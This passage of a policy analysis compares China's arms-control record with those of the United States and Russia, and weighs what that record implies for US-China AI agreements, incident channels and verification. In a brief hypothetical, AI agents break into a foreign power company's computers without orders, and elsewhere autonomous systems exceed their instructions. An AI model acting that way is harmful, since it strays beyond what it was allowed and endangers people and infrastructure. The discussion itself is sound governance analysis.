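The sanctions votes show that China does not object to all coercion, and it also uses coercion itself. When South Korea accepted an American missile defence battery in 2016 and 2017, China stopped group tours to the country and closed dozens of supermarkets owned by Lotte, which had provided the land. China's 2022 veto is also hard to reconcile with a narrower version of the principled explanation, that China accepts sanctions only when the Security Council approves them, because the vetoed proposal would have been a Council measure.

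China's silence on denuclearisation is even harder to explain by principle. For many years, Chinese officials said that North Korea should give up its weapons, and they could still say so without threatening it. China's interests explain the change much better, since Beijing now competes with Moscow for influence in Pyongyang.

In 2006 China voted on the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Security Council. In June 2025, when the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, only China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The finding did not itself impose a penalty, but Israel attacked Iran the next day, so China could reasonably have feared that others would use the finding to justify force.

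The explanation based on interests also needs some correction. China helped Washington in 2006, 2015 and 2017, so Beijing does not oppose a measure just because the United States supports it. Growing rivalry may explain why China is less helpful now, but better relations have not made it more helpful again. China vetoed the Iran panel in the same month that Xi visited Washington. China also has not simply abandoned the rules when a partner asked. According to an analysis in Korea JoongAng Daily, Kim received almost every honour in Beijing in December, but not the sanctions relief his economy needed most.

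On balance, China's interests explain more of the record than its dislike of coercion does. China enforces nonproliferation when it fears the consequences of inaction more than the damage to a useful relationship. Its dislike of coercion is probably partly sincere, but China has set it aside when it had a strong enough reason.

### Enforcing an agreement

China is less dependable at enforcing agreements against other countries than at complying with those it has joined, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Complying mainly requires China to control its own factories and officials, whereas enforcement may require it to give up trade, anger a partner or risk disorder on its border because another government broke the rules. China could therefore keep its own promises under an agreement and still do little when a friendly country violated it.

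This record matters most for agreements whose penalties depend on China's vote or its customs officers. The sanctions on North Korea are still legally in force, and China has been able to enforce them less strictly without renouncing them. Snapback allowed UN sanctions on Iran to return without a Chinese veto, but it could not make China carry them out. Other governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on penalties they can impose without China, and by keeping the monitoring outside the Security Council. Eleven governments set up such monitoring for North Korea after the UN panel closed.

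China may be more willing to take on technical work, as it did at Arak. In May 2026 several outlets reported that Iran might send its 60% enriched uranium to China under a deal with the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran may consider transferring its uranium to China* reported that China's foreign ministry had left the possibility open, and suggested that Washington might insist on lasting access for American or IAEA inspectors. Such a demand would have tested whether China would let foreigners monitor another country's uranium on Chinese soil. But in November Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

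## The same tests applied to the United States and Russia

China has enforced the rules on Iran unevenly, but the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was still complying with it. We cannot tell whether China's overall record is unusually good or bad without comparing it with those of the governments that criticise it.

The table lists a breach as proven only if the government admitted it or nobody disputes the facts. All other breaches are listed as alleged, however strong the evidence. The Russian column includes the Soviet Union.

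| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties joined | NPT, BWC and CWC; signed the CTBT; no nuclear limits | NPT, BWC and CWC; signed the CTBT; nuclear limits with Moscow from 1972 to 2026 | NPT, BWC and CWC; signed the CTBT; nuclear limits with Washington from 1972 to 2026 |
| Treaties left | None | ABM (2002), INF (2019), Open Skies (2020) | Open Skies (2021), CFE (2023); suspended New START and withdrew its CTBT ratification (2023) |
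| Inspections accepted | Chemical sites and listed civilian nuclear sites | The same, plus nuclear missile, submarine and bomber bases until 2020 | The same as the United States |
| Proven breaches | No treaty, but the 1991 uranium sale to Iran broke its own pledge | Missed the CWC's deadline for destroying its stockpile | Missed the same deadline; secret biological programme; illegal radar |
| Alleged breaches | Magnets for Pakistan, toxin research, a past biological programme, a 2020 nuclear test | Missile launchers in Romania; reversible conversion of bombers and submarine tubes | INF missile, Novichok poisonings, small nuclear tests, a continuing biological programme |
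| Data published | No warhead numbers; civilian plutonium reports stopped after 2017 | Total stockpile in some years; deployed forces under New START | Deployed forces under New START until 2023; never its total stockpile |

### American exits and exemptions

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002 to build defences it prohibited. China was never a party, but the limits on American defences had also preserved the deterrent value of its small arsenal, so it had good reason to object.

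The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left in August 2019, after accusing Russia for years of violating it. Washington also wanted to be free to match China, which was not bound by the treaty and had built many such missiles. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, told the Senate that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it.

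The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights, and Russia left a year later.

Republican presidents made all three American exits, which were lawful because the treaties allowed members to withdraw after giving notice. Democratic presidents have been more favourable to such agreements, and two weeks after his inauguration Joe Biden agreed to extend New START for five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. A country that signs an agreement with Washington therefore has to worry that a new president might withdraw from it, as well as that the United States might cheat.

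American policy on nuclear testing is also uncertain. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992, but in October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that this department does not test nuclear weapons, and that some people thought Trump meant missiles. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But a year later, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests.

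The United States has also weakened inspections that it helped to design. A 1998 law lets the president refuse any CWC inspection that might threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Refusing an inspection on those grounds would probably put the country in breach, since the convention allows no reservations. If China had passed such a law, its critics would cite it as evidence of bad faith.

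The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the convention's final deadline. The U.S. Department of State's 2025 report gives the completion date but does not mention the missed deadline, and it judges the United States fully compliant. Missing the deadline was a fairly harmless breach, because inspectors were watching the stockpile and the convention's other members had agreed to let the work continue. Russia missed the same deadline, finishing in 2017.

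### Soviet and Russian breaches

The most serious proven breach in the table is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret work on germ weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention in January 1984. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin confirmed its existence in April 1992.

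The State Department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it. Its evidence includes continuing renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. Russia denies having such a programme, and the renovation could also serve legitimate research.

The Soviet Union also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States discovered it by satellite in 1983, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989.

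The INF dispute concerned Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. Washington said Russia had tested it well beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit, and America's NATO allies agreed. Russia admitted the missile existed but said its range was slightly below the limit. It countered that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but 16 days after leaving the treaty it fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's complaint more plausible but did not prove that the launchers in Romania could do the same.

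In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Less than six months earlier, the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical stockpile. Skripal survived, but a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a perfume bottle containing the poison. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a similar agent. The OPCW identified the poisons but did not say who had used them. Russia denies responsibility, but a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack on Skripal. Routine inspections were unlikely to prevent these poisonings because Russia had never declared a Novichok programme.

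Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023, and Putin presented this as matching the American position. The State Department has assessed that Russia conducted small nuclear tests after 1996 without giving the notice that an older treaty requires. Outsiders cannot verify this assessment from the public evidence, just as they cannot verify China's alleged 2020 test.

Washington's accusations have a mixed record. It was right about the Soviet biological programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar years before Moscow admitted to either, but wrong about the *Yinhe* and about Iraq's weapons in 2003. An American allegation against China therefore deserves serious attention but is not proof.

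### What New START allowed each side to see

The United States and Russia have accepted far more nuclear verification than China. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each could deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The two governments checked each other in four ways:

- They exchanged figures on their warheads, missiles and bombers and updated them every six months, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains.
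- They notified each other of changes and movements. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a total of 1,800 notifications in the first year. The United States had to report, for example, when a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours.
- Each could carry out 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) specifies ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.
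- They shared flight data from up to five missile tests a year.

At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. This let inspectors check compliance without learning everything about the weapon.

These were routine inspections, like the OPCW's visits to Chinese factories, but at far more sensitive sites. buzb.uz's *New START expires* puts the total at more than 300 inspections over ten years. That is plausible, since two countries each making 18 visits a year would make 324 in nine years.

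Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said the West wanted to defeat Russia in Ukraine, and that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites in those circumstances. Russia stopped sharing data but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, withheld its own data and revoked the Russian inspectors' visas.

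Putin's worry about helping an enemy resembles China's, even though Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. China may therefore refuse inspections even after matching the American arsenal if it still expects a war with the United States.

After the suspension, American officials had to rely on satellites and other intelligence instead of inspections, so they could not be sure whether Russia was keeping to the treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they judged Russia had done nothing "large-scale" above those limits, but may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

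In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did too. Trump called this a "good idea", but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump wanted a new treaty instead. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. His pledge is a unilateral statement, the lowest step on the ladder, and it replaced an agreement that had once included inspections. American officials met the Russians in Geneva that month and planned to meet the Chinese the next day (Fakti.bg, 2026, *Reuters*). But by August, Фещук reported, Moscow and Washington had no arms control dialogue.

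### Did China simply have less to break?

Washington and Moscow accepted much more intrusive nuclear verification than China did, and they also left or broke major treaties. China accepted less verification, so it had fewer chances to leave or break such treaties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every government has a 10% chance of breaking each demanding treaty it joins. A government that joins ten has a 65% chance of breaking at least one, while one that joins two has a 19% chance. The second government would probably have a cleaner record even though it was no more honest.

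China could not withdraw from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, as the United States did, because it had never joined them. Its record of never leaving a treaty is therefore weak evidence that it would stay in a demanding one. China has also dropped some voluntary commitments, such as reporting its civilian plutonium stocks, when they became inconvenient.

It explains the secret breaches less well, because many of the worst ones involved treaties with little or no inspection. Neither the BWC nor the ABM Treaty had inspectors. INF inspections ended in 2001, before Russia began testing the missile the United States complained about. Nobody has proved that either side exceeded New START's limits while inspections were running. Governments seem to have cheated most where they expected not to be caught, so China had opportunities to cheat too.

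The fairest way to compare the three countries is by their conduct under treaties they all joined. On the public evidence, Russia clearly has the worst record under the BWC and CWC. The United States has no proven breach as serious as the Soviet biological programme, and it has been more open than China about its past weapons work. China has no proven breach of either convention, but if the American claim about its past biological programme is true, its conduct was closer to the Soviet Union's than its official record suggests.

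This comparison is evidence against the idea that authoritarian governments all cheat in the same way. China and the Soviet Union were both one-party states, but only the Soviet Union has admitted to violating a major treaty. It doesn't rule out that China cheated and hid it better. If no Soviet scientists had defected and Yeltsin had said nothing, the Soviet biological weapons programme might still be in the "alleged" row.

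### Is the comparison unfair to China?

China's defenders can object that it never faced the same obligations. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits to control an arms race they had started, and China had far fewer weapons. Soviet history supports this objection. The Congressional Research Service notes that talks on strategic limits began after Moscow had reached rough parity with Washington. The first agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification, and Moscow did not accept regular inspections of its missile bases until the INF Treaty of 1987. China is being asked to accept limits and inspections from a much weaker position than the Soviet Union's. France has stayed outside such limits too, and in March 2026 President Macron announced plans to enlarge its arsenal (Perry World House, 2026).

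The reply is that China chose to avoid these obligations, and that this choice is evidence of its intentions. The INF Treaty, for example, gave China a military advantage by barring its rivals from building missiles that China was building in large numbers, and China opposed proposals to extend the treaty to other countries. A government that valued such limits for their own sake might at least have offered to discuss terms.

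But a government that openly refuses to join a treaty is being honest about its unwillingness to be bound, unlike one that joins and cheats. China's refusals are therefore good evidence that it will be hard to persuade it to accept limits, but much weaker evidence that it would break limits it had accepted. Russia's record is almost the reverse, since it has accepted demanding obligations and violated some of them.

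China's smaller arsenal does not excuse its refusal to agree on launch notices with the United States. Even after Russia suspended New START, the United States kept notifying it of missile launches and major bomber exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989. The US government still thought these notices were worth giving, although it and Russia were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine.

China's refusal to accept limits has also made it harder for the United States and Russia to keep their own. Perry World House names American concern about China's build-up, along with the war in Ukraine, as a key obstacle to extending New START. China urged Washington to accept Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits, but China's growing arsenal gave Washington a reason to refuse.

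## What China has accepted and refused on AI so far

Neither China nor the United States has accepted a binding limit on AI. Both have made unilateral statements and joined political pledges, which are the two weakest forms of commitment. The next strongest is a binding treaty without verification. The closest either country has come to that was in September 2024, when the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The United States has not ratified the convention, which does not cover national defence, and China took no part in negotiating it.

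AI pledges require little of the governments that sign them, so signing one is weak evidence of sincerity. China's refusals are more informative, because it has turned down some pledges that would have required very little.

### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In April 2018 China told the group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its working paper gave such weapons five basic features:

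- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

Hardly any weapon would meet this definition. A drone that finds, selects and attacks vehicles without human approval would be legal if its operator could call it back. Few commanders would want an indiscriminate weapon that they could not stop, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. In a 2022 paper, China kept the five features, called weapons with them "unacceptable", and proposed regulating the rest.

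A treaty on these terms would be binding, which is more than the United States has offered. Washington has opposed any new treaty on autonomous weapons and relies on a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. But in November 2023, a UN General Assembly committee voted on a resolution that set no limits on weapons and asked the secretary-general to gather governments' views on the subject. The United States voted in favour and China abstained.

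China supported a legal ban but defined it to exclude the weapons China itself was most likely to deploy, as it had in its draft treaty on space weapons.

### Declarations signed and refused

China set out its general position in a December 2021 paper on regulating military uses of AI. It asked governments not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and said that humans should control weapons and be able to suspend them at any time. It also warned that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. The paper is a unilateral statement that leaves each government to judge whether its own weapons are under control.

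In November 2023, at a British summit on AI safety, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration is a political pledge and does not commit any government to restrict a model. The next day, a smaller group that included the United States agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. China was not in that group, but its absence was not clearly a refusal, because the British hosts had planned some sessions for like-minded countries only.

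China's choices at three summits on responsible military AI are easier to interpret, because it attended all three and could have endorsed the outcome each time:

- At The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general call for responsible use.
- In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the American one, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China did not.
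- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles. Neither China nor the United States did.

None of these texts was binding or included verification, so fear of inspectors cannot explain China's refusals. One possible reason is that China prefers the UN, where it has more influence over the wording. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office says that rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms. But China endorsed the first text at the same series of summits, so an objection to the forum does not fully explain the refusals. The Seoul text was also more specific and dealt with nuclear weapons.

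### Geneva, Seoul and Lima

The Biden administration held only one round of official talks with China on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

Washington also wanted China to match a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi and Biden made a political pledge agreeing on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

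China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint two months earlier. The blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, which could cover the software that analyses radar and satellite data to warn of an attack. The Lima wording covers only the decision. China may have preferred the narrower promise because it is building an early warning system that would let it fire back within minutes. But China has not given this reason, and the nuclear passage was only one part of the Seoul text.

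The Lima pledge is weak evidence of restraint. No leader is likely to want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war, least of all in a system as centralised as China's, so an insincere government would have signed as readily as a sincere one. Neither side can check whether the other has kept the pledge. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, called the pledge an important point of agreement, but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. They could do so without breaking the pledge as long as a person still made the final decision, even if that person had two minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on.

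### The AI dialogue of 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first meeting in September, during trade consultations in New York. The Americans proposed a system for telling each other about AI incidents that affect national security. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, he and Trump approved a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

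China and the United States did not issue a joint text. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry and the White House described the outcome in similar terms but gave it different names. The ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use that wording. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control.

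The difference over the name probably matters little, but neither account defines an incident, which is a bigger problem. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers without orders from anyone. The channel would be useful if Washington warned Beijing promptly and Beijing believed the warning. But unless the two governments have agreed that such a break-in counts as an incident and how soon to report it, each can decide what to tell the other, as China already does with its missile launches.

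Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States use their November talks to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also wanted constraints on a government that failed to report. That would go beyond anything China has accepted on missile launches. The account said it had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, but its proposals are not official policy.

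Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be much broader than the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, a general principle that does not mention military operations.

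Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details on their content or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent's version is an American claim about a private conversation, and we should not count it as a Chinese commitment until Beijing confirms it. Confirming it in writing would commit China to very little, since "involved" could mean almost anything from approving a target to switching on a computer.

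The White House had said the next round of the dialogue would take place by November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. The article appeared before that date, so it is not evidence that the meeting took place, and the outcome remains unclear.

The dialogue survived a dispute that might have ended it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Eight days later Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the talks as due that month. China had broken off nuclear talks over a similar dispute in 2024, so it may value the AI dialogue more, or it may have wanted to protect the wider improvement in relations. A dispute could still end the AI talks,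 because the two governments are preparing them within their trade negotiations.

### Confidence-building or arms control?

Erica Lonergan argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement are confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating a crisis by accident. She says they are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and would involve no verification or enforcement.

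Her distinction matters for judging China's intentions. China's agreement to the channel shows that it wants to avoid an unnecessary war, but it is almost no evidence that China would accept limits. Even a government that planned to build the most dangerous AI it could would benefit from a way to explain an accident.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University have proposed going further. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and they published their proposals shortly before the September summit. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim would struggle to tell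 whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang wanted to prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and also to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. This would reduce the ambiguity in both the Lima pledge and Bessent's account. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. If they did, the result would still be a political pledge unless they added a treaty or a way to verify compliance.

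Jiang's other idea, a military hotline for AI incidents, has a more practical weakness. Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A cyberattack by AI might leave only minutes to respond. We will learn more about China's intentions from whether its officials answer the hotline in the first real incident than from their agreement to install it.

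In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment defends modest talks of this kind. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and wants each country to make its own AI safer while learning what the other is doing. In a detailed technical discussion, American officials can often tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought about a risk and worked on safeguards, so they need not rely on assurances that Beijing takes it seriously. Sheehan acknowledges that this would be evidence of competence rather than good intentions.

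Sheehan also notes that China requires its own companies to register and test AI models. The Chinese government therefore already has some of the information that another country would want under an agreement, but it has not accepted any obligation to share it.

### What the white paper asks for

In the 2025 white paper, the same office wrote about AI and other weapons at the same time, so the table can directly compare what China says it wants in each field.

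| Field | Legal form | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cuts by the largest powers | Legally binding | "Verifiable" |
| Fissile material for weapons | Treaty | "Internationally verifiable" |
| Biological weapons | Legally binding protocol | "Effective verification mechanism" |
| Weapons in space | Legally binding instrument | Not mentioned |
| Cyberspace | New legal instruments, when conditions permit | Not mentioned |
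| Military AI | "Governance framework based on broad consensus" | Not mentioned |

China asks for less on military AI than in any other row of the table. AI may still be too difficult to verify for China to demand verification, but it could have proposed a treaty anyway, as it did when it proposed a binding ban on space weapons and left verification for later. The State Council Information Office does not mention China's support for a legal ban on some autonomous weapons. It says only that China has contributed to the expert group's non-binding "guiding principles".

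The most likely explanation is that China does not want to restrict a technology in which it is trying to catch up. The office says that China will not join an AI arms race, but also that China is equipping its forces with AI, which the office calls "military intelligence", in line with global military trends. It insists that every country has a right to develop the technology for peaceful purposes. Chinese specialists who resent the nuclear test ban could see an early limit on AI as the same mistake. This explanation fits both the cost reading and the weaker-party reading.

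An omission from one policy paper is limited evidence, since a government may not have settled its position on a new subject. But China's position had not visibly changed by October 2026, when Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, addressed the UN. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that he offered four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. None of these principles requires a government to let others check its conduct.

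### American conduct on the same items

| Item | Step on the ladder | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on some autonomous weapons | Binding treaty, if anyone concluded it | Supports a very narrow one | Opposes a new treaty |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political pledge | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI summit, The Hague, 2023 | Political pledge | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, 2024 | Political pledge | Refused | Endorsed |
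| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Political pledge | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris AI summit statement, 2025 | Political pledge | Signed | Refused |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, 2026 | Political pledge | Refused | Refused |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Political pledge | Agreed | Agreed, having proposed the channel |

Until the end of 2024, the United States was more willing than China to make pledges about military AI. In 2023 it drafted a political declaration on the subject, which more than 50 countries have endorsed but China has not. Since Trump returned to office, the United States has rejected both the Paris statement and the A Coruña principles. Trump said in Shenzhen, during the same trip on which he promised joint guardrails, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

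China can therefore reasonably answer critics who say it alone is blocking rules on AI. Its position has also been steadier than Washington's, though mainly because it has consistently preferred broad principles to specific commitments. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The United States has not offered China binding limits or inspections on AI, so we do not know whether Beijing would refuse them.

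## How far the weapons record carries over to AI

Nobody has yet offered China a demanding commitment on AI, so the best available evidence of how it would respond is whether it accepted or refused the most similar commitments in the past. This evidence is less reliable for more demanding commitments, because there are fewer precedents and because AI differs from warheads in ways that could change what China wants.

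### Six possible commitments

1. An incident hotline. Each government would warn the other when an AI system caused serious harm across the border or seemed about to. China agreed to set one up in September 2026. The nearest precedent is its missile-test notices, where it decides each time whom to tell and how late. China would probably install the hotline and decide case by case what to report. The Straits Times quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked who would sit at each end. An official with no authority to speak could tell Washington very little.

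2. Shared safety tests. Specialists would use agreed methods to check models for dangerous abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing, which would mean sharing methods but not necessarily results. There is a commercial precedent for going further. In 2018 the Chinese company Huawei, which wanted to sell 5G equipment in Britain, agreed to technical checks by British security agencies and to open its source code to outsiders in Brussels, according to the German foreign policy magazine IPG-Journal. The Chinese government, by contrast, let the Wuhan Institute of Virology teach foreigners about laboratory safety but would not let them audit it. China will probably share methods readily, and results only when it gains something in return.

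3. Declared training runs. Developers create an advanced model by having thousands of chips process data for weeks or months. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which China and the United States would declare every such run above a set amount of computation before it began. China already tells the OPCW each year what some of its chemical plants expect to produce. But it stopped reporting its civilian plutonium before the stock was likely to grow. A leading laboratory's largest training run is more like plutonium than pesticide, so China might declare its runs at first and stop once they became more valuable.

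4. A chip register. Each government would record who owns the most advanced AI chips and where they are. China has notified the IAEA of its nuclear imports and exports since 1993, so it could manage the paperwork. However, an honest register would show Washington which chips had reached China despite American export controls, and which companies to punish. It would also revive the dispute over how to list Taiwan. China is likely to refuse while the controls last.

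5. Visits to declared data centres. These would be routine inspections, in which visitors compared a site's chips and records with the host's declaration. China has hosted hundreds of inspections of this kind at chemical plants, and it lets the IAEA into civilian nuclear sites of its own choosing. It might accept visits to commercial data centres, with rules to protect trade secrets, and leave military ones off the list. Washington and Moscow went much further under the START I treaty of 1991. Wasil and colleagues describe inspectors who stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a limited item. China has never agreed to anything similar.

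6. Challenge inspection with a cap on training. The parties would agree on a maximum size for training runs and use challenge inspections to enforce it. China accepted challenge inspection under the CWC for weapons it said it had already given up. It has refused every ceiling on the nuclear weapons it is still building. A cap on AI training is much more like a ceiling on warheads, so the precedents suggest that China would refuse.

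China may not find each of these steps harder than the last. Visits to a few commercial data centres could be easier for Beijing to accept than a chip register, because it could choose the sites and would not have to reveal how many chips the country has. But visits without a register would offer limited reassurance, since outsiders would not know how many chips were at other sites.

### Silos, fermenters and data centres

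Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why governments have managed to limit some technologies but not others. They apply these variables to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

The first variable is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more to catch a violation. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others.

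| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | How widely it is used | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easy | Narrowly | Limits that each side could check by satellite |
| Uranium enrichment plants | Hard | Narrowly | IAEA inspections in countries without nuclear weapons |
| Fermenters | Hard | Very widely | A ban on biological weapons, without verification |
| Data centres | Hard, although the buildings are easy to find | Very widely | Nothing so far |

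Governments sometimes accept inspections even when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They let inspectors into enrichment plants because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone", where the uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would also expose other secrets, and they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They argue that inspectors could verify limits on the most capable models only by seeing algorithms and training data, which are valuable to armies as well as companies.

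This objection applies most clearly to a treaty that bans military AI and allows civilian AI, because inspectors would have to find out what each model was for. A cap on training would cover every large run whatever its purpose, so inspectors would mainly need to measure computation. Physical signs would help them, since a large cluster of chips needs a lot of power, cooling and networking equipment. But military and civilian computing would still be integrated under a cap. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and that a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

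China's experience with chemical inspections is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. Civilian industry uses chemicals widely, but a modern army has little need for nerve agents, so OPCW inspections risked exposing company secrets more than military ones. Inspecting a data centre could expose both kinds of secret.

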